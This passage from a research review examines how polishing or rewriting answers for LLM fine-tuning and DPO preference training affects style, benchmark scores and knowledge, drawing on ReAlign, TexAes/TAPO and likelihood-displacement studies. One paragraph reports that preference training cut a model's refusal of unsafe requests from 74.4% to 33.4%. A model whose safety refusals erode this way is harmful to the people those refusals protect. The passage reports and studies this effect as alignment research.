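A sample response to a problem about buying books shows the style drift. The model trained on polished answers had learned to use the maths template, even though this problem didn't need it. Its response stated the total of $280 twice and used the labels "Step-by-step solution", "Detailed explanation" and "Correct result and conclusion", which closely follow the template's wording. The model trained on the original answers reached the same total without the labels.

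### Smaller gains in conversation

The effects were modest outside maths. The team combined four results from automated judges into a score out of roughly 10. Training on rewritten answers raised this score by 0.06 to 0.27 across three datasets and two models. Scores for the second turn of a conversation fell in three of the six cases, perhaps because ReAlign had rewritten only first turns.

The best-known claim about ReAlign is that 5% of the polished data produced 67% of the gain in general alignment. It is based on results from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 machine-written answers. LLaMA-2 scored 5.17 with no polished answers, 5.35 when they made up 5% of the collection (about 2,600 answers), and 5.44 with all of them (29.9% of the collection). The first 5% thus accounted for 0.18 of the total gain of 0.27, or 67%. The score was slightly lower at 10% and 20% than at 5%, so the exact figure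 of 67% means little.

While the judges' scores levelled off, scores on knowledge tests rose steadily, from 35.3 with no polished answers to 36.8 at 5% and 37.9 with all of them. The team thinks a model needs only a few examples to learn a style. If so, mixing a small polished collection into a large training set could affect the style of a model's answers more than the collection's size would suggest.

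Retrieval mattered more on Open-Platypus than in maths. ReAlign raised LLaMA-2's general score from 6.18 to 6.24, but without retrieval the score stayed at 6.18. GPT-4 rated factual accuracy at 5.1 out of 10 for the original answers, 5.3 for rewriting without retrieval and 5.5 for the full method, so about half of the gain in accuracy came from rewriting alone. When the team removed the rewriter's option to decline, factual accuracy rose to 5.6 but the general score fell to 6.17, which the team attributes to rewrites that ignored what the prompt asked for.

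The team also compared the readability of answers from models trained on polished data with answers from models trained on the original data. GPT-4 judged the pairs, and so did the authors, who didn't know which model had written which answer.

| Training set | Judged by | Polished-data model better | Tie | Original-data model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-4 | 28.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |
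| Alpaca | People | 20.0% | 71.3% | 8.8% |
| No Robots | GPT-4 | 35.0% | 31.3% | 33.8% |
| No Robots | People | 35.0% | 43.8% | 21.3% |
| Open-Platypus | GPT-4 | 40.0% | 38.8% | 21.3% |
| Open-Platypus | People | 30.0% | 47.5% | 22.5% |

People called more ties than GPT-4 in every case. *Reformatted Alignment* suggests that GPT-4 may respond to surface structure and overlook content, while people read more carefully. If so, the polished-data model should have a larger lead when GPT-4 is the judge, but this was true only for Open-Platypus, where it led by 18.7 points with GPT-4 and 7.5 with people. For Alpaca and No Robots, it led by 11.2 and 13.7 points with people, and by 2.5 and 1.2 with GPT-4. People may instead be more willing to call a close comparison a tie. The human votes are evidence that rewriting improved readability, but they came from a small group of raters with a stake in the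 method.

### Refining answers for clarity, structure and tone

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a test closer to everyday polishing, without task-specific formats or retrieval. They had Llama 3.1 70B revise the answers in three collections to be clearer, better organised and friendlier. They fine-tuned four small models on the original and the revised answers, then had a GPT-4 judge compare the results. The win rates included a statistical correction for length, and 50% would mean no preference.

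| Collection | Source of the original answers | Win rate of models trained on refined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (cleaned version) | GPT-4 | 52.2% to 56.3% |
| LIMA | Mostly web pages, with some written by researchers | 59.6% to 64.3% |
| Dolly | People | 60.2% to 69.8% |

Refinement helped most when people had written the original answers and only slightly when GPT-4 had written them. An and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers left little room for improvement. The GPT-4 judge may also have already scored those answers highly because they were in GPT-4's style. Either way, developers who rewrite a strong model's output, as is now common, may gain the least.

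The same study trained models on answers alone, without prompts, and they still followed most instructions at test time. Refining their training answers raised win rates by similar amounts for Dolly (61.5% to 70.5%), while the results for Alpaca were close to even. The benefit can therefore come from learning what a good answer looks like in general, without learning a better match between requests and answers. This fits the finding that a few polished answers can have a large effect.

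This experiment has a proper control arm, but An and colleagues judged the refined data by win rate alone, although they tested models trained on the original answers for knowledge, reasoning and maths. Correcting the win rate for length doesn't remove any preference for headings, lists or a friendly tone. The rewriter also changed clarity, structure and tone together.

The published examples give some reason for concern that refining answers changes their content. One original LIMA answer explains why airlines turn off cabin lights for take-off and landing. It says crews adjust the lights to match conditions outside, usually at dusk, night or dawn. The refined version instead presents dimming as a general practice that is "especially important" at those times. It also drops the original's example of a fire on one side of the aircraft.

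In another example, two trained models were asked how to care for a wooden table. The one trained on LIMA answers gave a plain bulleted list that included advice on humidity. The one trained on refined answers wrote titled sections and numbered steps, but it also advised keeping chairs at least a foot away from the table, which is impractical for anyone who wants to sit at it. An and colleagues use this pair to illustrate output that the judge prefers.

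### Why rewritten answers may be easier to learn from

The usual explanation for gains like ReAlign's in maths is that models write out more intermediate steps than people do. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, argue that familiarity matters too, by which they mean how probable the model already finds an answer before training. They measure it by perplexity. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

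$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. Perplexity is computed from the same sum, so it expresses the model's starting loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Answers written by language models had lower perplexity than human ones, even when they came from a different model than the one being fine-tuned.

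Ren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The model solved 41.3% of the test problems before training and only 43.4% after training on human solutions. After training on solutions that GPT-4 wrote from scratch, which averaged 180 tokens, the model solved 59.7%. When GPT-4 instead expanded the human solutions to an average of 315 tokens while keeping their style, the model solved 50.6%, so the added detail helped, but less than the shorter solutions in GPT-4's own style did.

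The team next had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 paraphrase their solutions, and sorted the versions into sets with lower and higher perplexity. Training on the lower-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, across two trained models and three tests. Mistral, for example, solved 30.3% of algebra problems after training on GPT-4's lower-perplexity set and 23.1% after training on its higher-perplexity set. The comparison depends on every paraphrase keeping the reasoning intact, which seems doubtful because models often change claims when they paraphrase.

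For Claude, the lower-perplexity set has scores identical to those of its original answers, so that set is probably the originals without paraphrasing. If so, rewriting good model-written answers in less natural wording made them worse training data. Rewriting can therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on the answers a developer starts with.

ReAlign and the refinement experiment both used a rewriter stronger than most of the models they trained, so some of the benefit could have come from the rewriter's greater knowledge. Ren and colleagues removed this possibility by having Mistral-7B rewrite the human solutions in its own style before training on them. They kept only rewrites that reached the right final answer. Mistral's GSM8K score rose from 43.4% to 51.0%, although it trained on 737 solutions instead of 1,000. Its score on a test of common-sense questions rose only from 68% to 69%.

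The same experiment shows why checking final answers matters. Mistral was given the correct solution each time, but only 73.7% of its GSM8K rewrites and 24% of its algebra rewrites passed the check. Today's rewriters are far better at maths and would probably fail far less often.

### Uniform style, familiar style and quality

Answers by many people vary in form, and rewriting makes them more uniform. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested whether this uniformity explains the benefit of training on rewritten answers. They compared human answers to questions from Stack Exchange and LIMA with a model's rewrites of those answers and with new answers the model wrote without seeing the human ones. GPT-4 rated samples of the training answers for correctness, and the table shows its ratings for the Stack Exchange answers, followed by the results after training. The coding tests measured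 how often a program worked at the first attempt. For the last column, Llama 3 70B compared answers from the models trained on LIMA questions with GPT-4's answers.

| Training answers | Rated correctness (coding) | Coding tests passed | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.70 | 26.56% | 1.93% |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten | 3.70 | 29.82% | 3.64% |
| GPT-3.5, new | 3.45 | 31.00% | 5.67% |
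| Llama 2 70B, rewritten | 3.54 | 29.82% | 3.96% |
| Llama 2 70B, new | 2.71 | 30.89% | 6.25% |
| Llama 2 13B, rewritten | 2.68 | 26.61% | 3.77% |
| Llama 2 13B, new | 1.70 | 26.42% | 6.22% |

GPT-3.5's rewrites of the coding answers provide some of the best evidence that form itself can help. They matched the originals in rated correctness and varied about as much in perplexity, but much less in vocabulary. Training on them raised the coding score by more than 3 points. The rewrites were rated slightly more helpful, though, so content may have contributed a little. The team excluded rewrites whose perplexity or similar measures strayed far from the original's, which left 944 of the 10,000 Stack Exchange examples. The result therefore applies to rewrites that stayed close to their originals, and may not hold for careless ones.

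Li and colleagues found that a uniform style couldn't make up for a large loss of quality, as the coding results for Llama 2 13B show. However, training on Llama 2 13B's new answers to the LIMA questions more than tripled the win rate, even though they were rated less correct than the human answers (3.48 against 4.14). Appearance can influence an automated judge but not a coding test, which runs the program. The two columns involve different questions and different trained models, so they don't prove that the judge was responding to style, but they show that training on less accurate answers can still produce a much higher win rate.

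Answers that a model wrote from scratch usually produced better results than rewrites, as Ren and colleagues also found. If a developer only wants higher scores and has a capable model, discarding the human answers may work better than rewriting them. Rewriting is more useful when the human answers contain something a model wouldn't produce by itself. For example, one human answer in LIMA explains why football's governing body opposed instant replay and quotes its president, while GPT-3.5's new answer gives only general reasons.

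Neither study fully separates the effects of uniformity and familiarity, because answers written by a single model are usually both uniform and familiar. ReAlign's variant with special markers partly separates them, because its text is uniform but unlike ordinary writing. Mistral learned less from this variant than from the standard ReAlign format, which fits the familiarity explanation, but LLaMA-2 learned about equally well from both.

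Model-written text may be even more familiar to newer models. Web pages used to train DeepSeek's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). If so, the familiarity explanation predicts a larger benefit from rewriting human answers, but little from rewriting answers a model wrote.

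### Readable reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

Readability shaped the training of DeepSeek-R1. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between set markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

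*DeepSeek-R1* describes a new first stage in training R1 that used thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. The contents list of the *Nature* supplement includes a prompt "for producing a human-readable solution" in the materials for this stage. Reinforcement learning followed, then another round of fine-tuning on both reasoning and general answers, and finally more reinforcement learning with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

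DeepSeek kept three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, but comparing the model at different stages can't isolate the effect of rewriting. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, so the first stage introduced fine-tuning, a particular selection of problems and a new style of reasoning at the same time. Isolating the effect would require a control model fine-tuned on the same solutions before anyone made them readable. The finished model's chat performance is even harder to attribute, because DeepSeek added general instructions and preference rewards in the last 400 steps of the final stage.

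In a separate test of one aspect of readability, DeepSeek rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for keeping its reasoning in one language. The reward equaled the share of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. Although the experiment didn't involve rewriting, it shows that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance.

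This is compatible with ReAlign's results in maths, where the original GSM8K solutions were terse and making them readable meant adding steps. R1-Zero already wrote long chains of reasoning in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, often after the word "wait". According to DeepSeek's supplement, human-written answers often leave out this kind of reflection and checking, which is one reason why fine-tuning on them can limit a model. A rewriter told to tidy up a chain of reasoning could easily treat a false start and its correction as clutter. The polished version would reach the same answer and read better, but a model trained on it would have fewer examples of how to notice a mistake.

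## Preference training that marks the polished answer as better

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on only the polished answers. Preference training also needs a worse answer to each prompt, and the results depend heavily on which answer is used. The fullest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who built TexAes, a collection that gives each prompt a polished answer, the original answer it came from, and a lower-rated answer. They trained Llama 3.1 models on different pairings of the three. These models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, but comparing the training runs still shows how each pairing affects a model.

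### How GPT-4o polished the answers

The answers come from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 rated model-written answers for honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. Jiang and colleagues used a version with 61,135 prompts, each with a higher-rated answer marked "chosen" and a lower-rated one marked "rejected". They treated the chosen answer as the original and gave it to GPT-4o along with the prompt it answered.

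The polishing prompt lists twelve features for GPT-4o to consider, including paragraph structure, headings, lists, bold type, tables and white space. Under the prompt, changes should be "reasonable and appropriate, rather than mandatory", and GPT-4o can leave a good answer unchanged. It left only 5,858 answers unchanged, or 9.6%.

The prompt doesn't tell GPT-4o to keep the facts, hedges or exceptions. The paper says the polished answer has the same semantic content as the original, but this is an assumption that a claim-by-claim comparison could have tested. The changes in length give some reason to doubt it. Polished answers were 49 tokens longer on average, and half of the changes fell between a cut of 7 tokens and an addition of 54. But one answer grew by 2,673 tokens and another shrank by 1,024, and changes that large must have altered the content.

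Some polished answers were wordy and unnatural, so the team dropped those with the most extreme changes in length and kept the middle 90%, which left 50,390 prompts. It then trained the 8-billion-parameter base model with and without this filter, and every score was better with it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length, the win rate was 24.06% with the filter and 20.62% without it. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10, the model scored 5.78 with the filter and 4.75 without it. The model's answers were also shorter with the filter, at 610 tokens instead of 649.

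### Why the training signal lands on layout

DPO starts from a problem in reinforcement learning, which is to find the model that earns the highest reward without moving too far from a reference model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, set out the derivation. The best model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

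Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. What remains is $\beta$ times the answer's gain in log-probability since training began. If we call this quantity $r_\theta(y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, the DPO loss given earlier becomes

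$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the original answer is "Two steps fix this: close the program, then delete the cache." The polished answer has the same opening, then a line break and the two steps as bullets. The table gives invented changes in log-probability after some training. The probability of a line break after the colon has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probability of continuing in prose has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4.

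| Part of the answer | Change in the polished answer | Change in the original answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two steps fix this:" | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| First token after the colon | +1.10 | −0.69 | +1.79 |
| Words of the two steps | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

Before training, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Jiang and colleagues used, the change at the colon alone lowers the loss to 0.608. The better wording of the steps alone lowers it only to 0.688. The model has become more likely to give the right steps in either layout, but most of that improvement cancels out in the loss.

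Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *TAB-PO* why the first row is exactly zero. Until the answers diverge, they have the same tokens in the same context, so each token raises the chosen answer's probability as much as the rejected answer's. After that, a word that appears in both answers follows different text in each, so its effects don't have to cancel. This explains the small remainder in the third row. They studied database-like records, where a few tokens carry the information and the rest are brackets and field names. They warn that much of DPO's update can go to tokens that don't affect whether the record is correct, but in a polished pair, some of those tokens are what training rewards.

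The same calculation applies to changes in meaning. If the rewriter changed "should fix" to "fixes" while adding the bullets, preference training would also make the more confident wording more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the polished answer would teach the model to write "fixes", but preference training on this pair would also teach it to avoid "should".

Ferrara and colleagues measured how strongly DPO can pick up a surface feature. They added a signature to every answer in a version of UltraFeedback and simulated annotators who, on average, favoured women's names. DPO raised the model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.498 to 0.964. The effect was much weaker for formatting in a dataset of real human votes. Answers with Markdown beat answers without it about 2.7 times as often as they lost to them, yet DPO raised the share of the model's answers with Markdown only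 from 58.3% to 61.8%, which is within the variation between training runs. In the same dataset, a similar preference for longer answers made the model's answers 96 tokens longer.

Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways, so the model can learn to tell the two answers apart without changing its use of Markdown. In TexAes, GPT-4o changed the layout of every answer it revised, so layout is a much more consistent clue to which answer is preferred. Ferrara and colleagues' test also measured Markdown coarsely, counting an answer with one bold word the same as one with five headings.

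### Ranking three answers instead of two

Jiang and colleagues wanted to train on all three answers at once, with the polished answer $y_t$ first, the original $y_w$ second and the rejected $y_l$ last. Their method is Textual Aesthetics Preference Optimization (TAPO). It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all three answers, then the better of the two that remain. The loss has one part for each choice:

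$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TA}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_\theta(y_t)}}{e^{r_\theta(y_t)} + e^{r_\theta(y_w)} + e^{r_\theta(y_l)}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAPO}} = w_{\text{TA}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TA}} + w_{\text{DPO}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TA}}$ falls as the polished answer becomes more likely relative to the other two. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss, with the original answer preferred over the rejected one. The weights $w_{\text{TA}}$ and $w_{\text{DPO}}$ scale the two losses, and both default to 1.

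At the start of training, every $r_\theta$ is zero, so the model in effect gives each of the three answers a one-third chance of being ranked first. The table shows how hard each loss pushes on each answer at that point, before multiplying by $\beta$. A positive number means the loss favours making the answer more likely.

| Training | Polished | Original | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, polished over original | +1/2 | −1/2 | not used |
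| DPO, polished over rejected | +1/2 | not used | −1/2 |
| TAPO, equal weights | +2/3 | +1/6 | −5/6 |

With equal weights, TAPO still pushes the original answer up slightly, because ranking it above the rejected answer pushes it up more than ranking it below the polished one pushes it down. This matters because the original was a good answer that GPT-4 had rated above the alternative. DPO that prefers the polished answer to the original trains the model against that good answer, including everything in it that the polished answer repeats in a different place. If the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TA}}$ is twice the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$, TAPO also pushes the original down, with a net push of −1/6.

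Jiang and colleagues tried ratios of $w_{\text{TA}}$ to $w_{\text{DPO}}$ from 2:1 to 1:5. For the base model, more weight on ordinary preferences improved results on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges answers to difficult user requests, but worsened the layout scores. For the instruction-tuned model, it gave little benefit and lowered the layout scores considerably.

### Replacing the original with the polished answer

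The clearest test of polishing keeps the rejected answer and replaces the chosen one. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter base model, which the team had first fine-tuned on Tulu-v2, a general instruction collection. Layout is the model's win rate against a GPT-4 baseline on appearance and readability, as judged by GPT-4o. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test scored without a judge.

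| Training of the base model | Layout | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 1.17 | 5.24 | 4.10 | 64.07 |
| DPO, original over rejected | 2.56 | 9.29 | 7.06 | 65.02 |
| DPO, polished over rejected | 25.79 | 24.06 | 9.04 | 63.17 |
| DPO, polished over original | 15.72 | 15.78 | 4.10 | 50.36 |
| DPO, original over rejected, then polished over original | 14.03 | 14.66 | 5.35 | 62.80 |
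| TAPO | 25.61 | 26.05 | 9.16 | 64.48 |

When the chosen answer was the polished version instead of the original, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.29% to 24.06%, while MMLU fell from 65.02 to 63.17 and MT-Bench from 5.92 to 5.78. The prompts may also have differed slightly, since UltraFeedback has about 11,000 more than TexAes, but that could hardly account for such a large gain on AlpacaEval.

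The gain has two plausible explanations. While making answers easier to understand, GPT-4o, a strong model, may have added useful explanations that the trained model then learned to give. Or the GPT-4 judge may have rewarded the layout, which AlpacaEval's length correction doesn't address. The results don't separate the two. The small drop on MMLU shows no gain in knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure how clearly a model explains things.

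The benefit was much smaller for a model that already used a lot of formatting. The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model had a layout win rate of 33.42% before training, compared with 1.17% for the base model. Replacing the original answer with the polished one raised its AlpacaEval score only from 44.19% to 45.82%. Most developers who polish answers today start from models that already format heavily, so their gains will probably be closer to this one.

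### Polished against original

When the rejected answer was the original, the two answers in each pair differed only in what GPT-4o had changed. After training on these pairs, the base model's AlpacaEval win rate tripled, from 5.24% to 15.78%, but its MMLU score fell from 64.07 to 50.36, a drop that a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed.

MMLU offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25, and a drop of almost 14 points is a large part of the model's original margin above chance. The drop may come from formatting rather than lost knowledge, since a model trained to open its answers with a heading or a bold phrase could lose marks on a test that expects a single letter.

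The instruction-tuned model's MMLU score hardly changed after the same training, going from 68.80 to 68.31. But its AlpacaEval score fell from 41.34% to 38.93% and its Arena-Hard score from 37.10% to 26.04%, even as its layout win rate rose from 33.42% to 46.89%. Jiang and colleagues say polished-over-rejected training gave better results because it covers both layout and general quality. This fits the scores but doesn't explain why training on pairs about layout lowered the base model's MMLU score so much.

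### Whether similar pairs explain the damage

DPO itself may be the cause. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". When both answers become less likely, the lost probability must go to other responses, which *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports are unlike those in the training data.

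Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why similarity matters. Let $g_w$ be the change to the model's parameters that would raise the chosen answer's log-probability fastest, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected answer. After one small DPO step, the changes in log-probability are roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big),$$

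where $C$ is a positive number. The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same change to the model would help both answers. Suppose $g_w$ has length 3, $g_l$ has length 4 and they point in nearly the same direction, so that their product is 10.8. The chosen answer then changes by $9 - 10.8 = -1.8$ and the rejected one by $10.8 - 16 = -5.2$, each multiplied by $C$. The gap has grown by 3.4, as DPO intends, but the good answer has become less likely.

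Yuan and colleagues worked out, under simplifying assumptions, how preference training changes the probability of each part of the chosen answer when the two answers differ in one word. The words before the difference stay equally likely, the differing word becomes more likely, and the identical words after it become less likely, so a longer shared ending lowers the probability of the whole answer. They confirmed this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more likely when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both continued with "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

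Yuan and colleagues also describe a remedy by Pal and colleagues, called DPO-Positive, whose authors had noticed the problem in pairs with few edits. It subtracts a penalty inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x))\big).$$

The penalty is zero unless the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training, in which case the loss rises at a rate set by $\lambda$. In Yuan and colleagues' summarization experiments, the penalty kept the chosen answer's probability rising, while plain DPO lowered the probability of both answers. Displacement can also worsen test results. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO can reduce accuracy when the answers in a pair differ by only a few edits.

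This explanation fits part of the TexAes results. A polished answer shares much more text with its original than with a rejected answer from another model, and the base model's MMLU score collapsed only with the polished-over-original pairs. It did not collapse with TAPO, which also trains the model to prefer the original to the rejected answer.

But the same pairs did little damage to the instruction-tuned model's MMLU score. They also did little damage to the base model when it had first trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, lowering its score only from 65.02 to 62.80. That first stage had hardly improved the model's layout, so it still had almost as much to learn about layout in the second. If similarity between the answers were enough to cause a collapse, both runs should have collapsed. Either something about the base model's starting point also mattered, or the 50.36 came from an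 unlucky run. The team reports only one score for each setting, and doesn't report the probabilities of the chosen answers, which would show whether displacement occurred.

Measuring similarity by the number of edits may also be misleading. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and found that edit distance did not predict which groups caused displacement. A measure based on the model's internal representations of the two answers predicted it well. In pairs that score high on this measure, the rejected answer is often longer than the chosen one. Polished answers, which are the chosen ones here, tended to be slightly longer than their originals, at least before filtering, which would make displacement less likely.

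Displacement can be harmless if the lost probability goes to other good answers, which Razin and colleagues think often happens in general instruction training. But displacement was harmful when they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, and training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

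An experiment by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, is close to the polishing setup and gives further reason to doubt that similar pairs are always harmful. They had GPT-4 Turbo make small revisions to answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct to improve their clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision was the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. For comparison, they paired the model's answers with new ones that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. They tested the models on two versions of MixEval-Hard, which has questions with known answers. The table shows the average change in points across training.

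| Chosen answer | Training method | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small revision | DPO | −1.68 | +2.77 |
| Small revision | APO-zero | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| New answer | DPO | −6.94 | −4.40 |
| New answer | APO-zero | −2.72 | −12.02 |

DPO on the similar pairs gave mixed results but no collapse, and it did better than DPO on the less similar ones. APO-zero is a loss that explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. With the similar pairs, it beat DPO on both versions of the test, which suggests that DPO's failure to protect the chosen answer's probability hurt its results there. With the new answers, APO-zero did better than DPO on the June version but far worse on the August one. GPT-4 Turbo also corrected mistakes when it revised, so the similar pairs differed in accuracy as well as presentation. In the published example, the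 revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three.

The kind of difference between two answers may therefore matter more than its size. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that is high when two answers have many of the differences a developer wants and few others. Pairs that differ only in layout meet this standard if the goal is better layout, but they have few useful differences if the goal is a better assistant overall, however well GPT-4o polished the answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen answer matters most and that the rejected answer is often less critical. In TexAes, however, the rejected answer mattered a great deal, since both polished pairings used the same polished answers with different rejected ones.

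A developer can detect displacement, in which the chosen answers become less likely during training, by tracking their log-probabilities on held-out prompts. If these fall steadily, it may help to add a penalty like the one in DPO-Positive or use rejected answers that differ more from the chosen ones. Tracking log-probabilities won't show whether the polished answers have lost hedges or exceptions, because a model can learn to omit these while the chosen answers become more likely.

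### Arena-Hard and the instruction-tuned models

The best argument for TAPO is that it improved AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores as well as layout. For the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the layout win rate rose from 33.42% to 50.85%, AlpacaEval from 41.34% to 49.84% and MT-Bench from 7.42 to 7.72, while MMLU stayed at 68.80. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the layout win rate rose from 53.18% to 63.22%, AlpacaEval from 45.03% to 51.26% and MT-Bench from 8.16 to 8.30.

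Jiang and colleagues say in their abstract that the method also improves performance on Arena-Hard. The base model's win rate did rise, from 4.10% to 9.16%, but both models in the main results table got worse, the smaller falling from 37.10% to 33.89% and the larger from 67.22% to 63.42%. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge a slight decline and note that Arena-Hard has more complex requests than the other two tests.

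Polishing may not have caused most of the decline under TAPO. The table shows results for the smaller instruction-tuned model.

| Training of the instruction-tuned model | Layout | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.42 | 41.34 | 37.10 |
| DPO, original over rejected | 30.92 | 44.19 | 34.74 |
| DPO, polished over rejected | 49.07 | 45.82 | 29.87 |
| DPO, polished over original | 46.89 | 38.93 | 26.04 |
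| TAPO | 50.85 | 49.84 | 33.89 |

Ordinary DPO on the original answers had already lowered the Arena-Hard score to 34.74%, and TAPO scored less than one point below that. One likely reason for the drop is the age of the data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen answers. A newer model trained on those answers may learn to give worse ones, however they are formatted.

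With ordinary DPO, though, replacing the original answer with the polished one lowered the score by a further 4.9 points, to 29.87%. Better layout evidently did not make up for some other loss on difficult requests, even though a GPT-4 judge might be expected to reward it. GPT-4o may have simplified the answers or dropped detail that complex requests need, but only comparing the content of the original and polished answers could show that.

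### Who judged the layout

GPT-4o both polished the training answers and scored the trained models' layout. It rewrote the answers under instructions about headings, lists, spacing and consistent style. It then judged the models on readability, visual organization, consistency and overall structure, using a prompt that mentions "appropriate headings, subheadings, lists, and other formatting elements". A high score therefore shows that a model learned the formatting in GPT-4o's rewrites. It is much weaker evidence that readers benefit, especially since other experiments have found that automated judges favour Markdown.

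In a second version of the test, the team displayed the answers as web pages and gave GPT-4o screenshots of them. This tests how the layout looks on a screen, where a table that is hard to read as raw text may be clear. But the judge and the four criteria were the same.

The human ratings are more independent. Two graduate students and a professor made 400 comparisons between TAPO models' answers and other models' answers to 50 Arena-Hard questions. By majority vote, they preferred the larger TAPO model's layout to that of the best existing open model in the study. Each pair of raters agreed 77.5% to 80.75% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with them 68.67% of the time when it read the text and 64.83% when it saw pictures, so it was a usable but imperfect substitute for their judgment.

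These ratings support the claim that TAPO makes answers look better to people. The raters judged only appearance and readability, not whether the answers were more accurate or helped anyone complete a task. The new style can also go too far. In one published example, an answer about the word "bug", the TAPO model bolded every occurrence of the word, which the paper presents as an improvement.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the TexAes experiments as of December 2026, but later work supports the broader concern that a model can learn a preference for formatting from its training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning with an English-language reward model used far more headings, lists and bold type than before. Training with a multilingual reward model increased headings but not bold type or lists. The paper advises people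 who build preference datasets to check how such features are distributed, because the trained model will learn them.

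## Training runs that differ only in the form of the answers

Polished answers usually differ from the originals in wording and content as well as layout, and no run in ReAlign's experiments isolated the layout. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained one model on four versions of the same answers, three times on each version. Han then measured how often the model answered questions it should leave open and how often it volunteered warnings about financial risk, both of which are unrelated to style.

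### What a control run has to hold fixed

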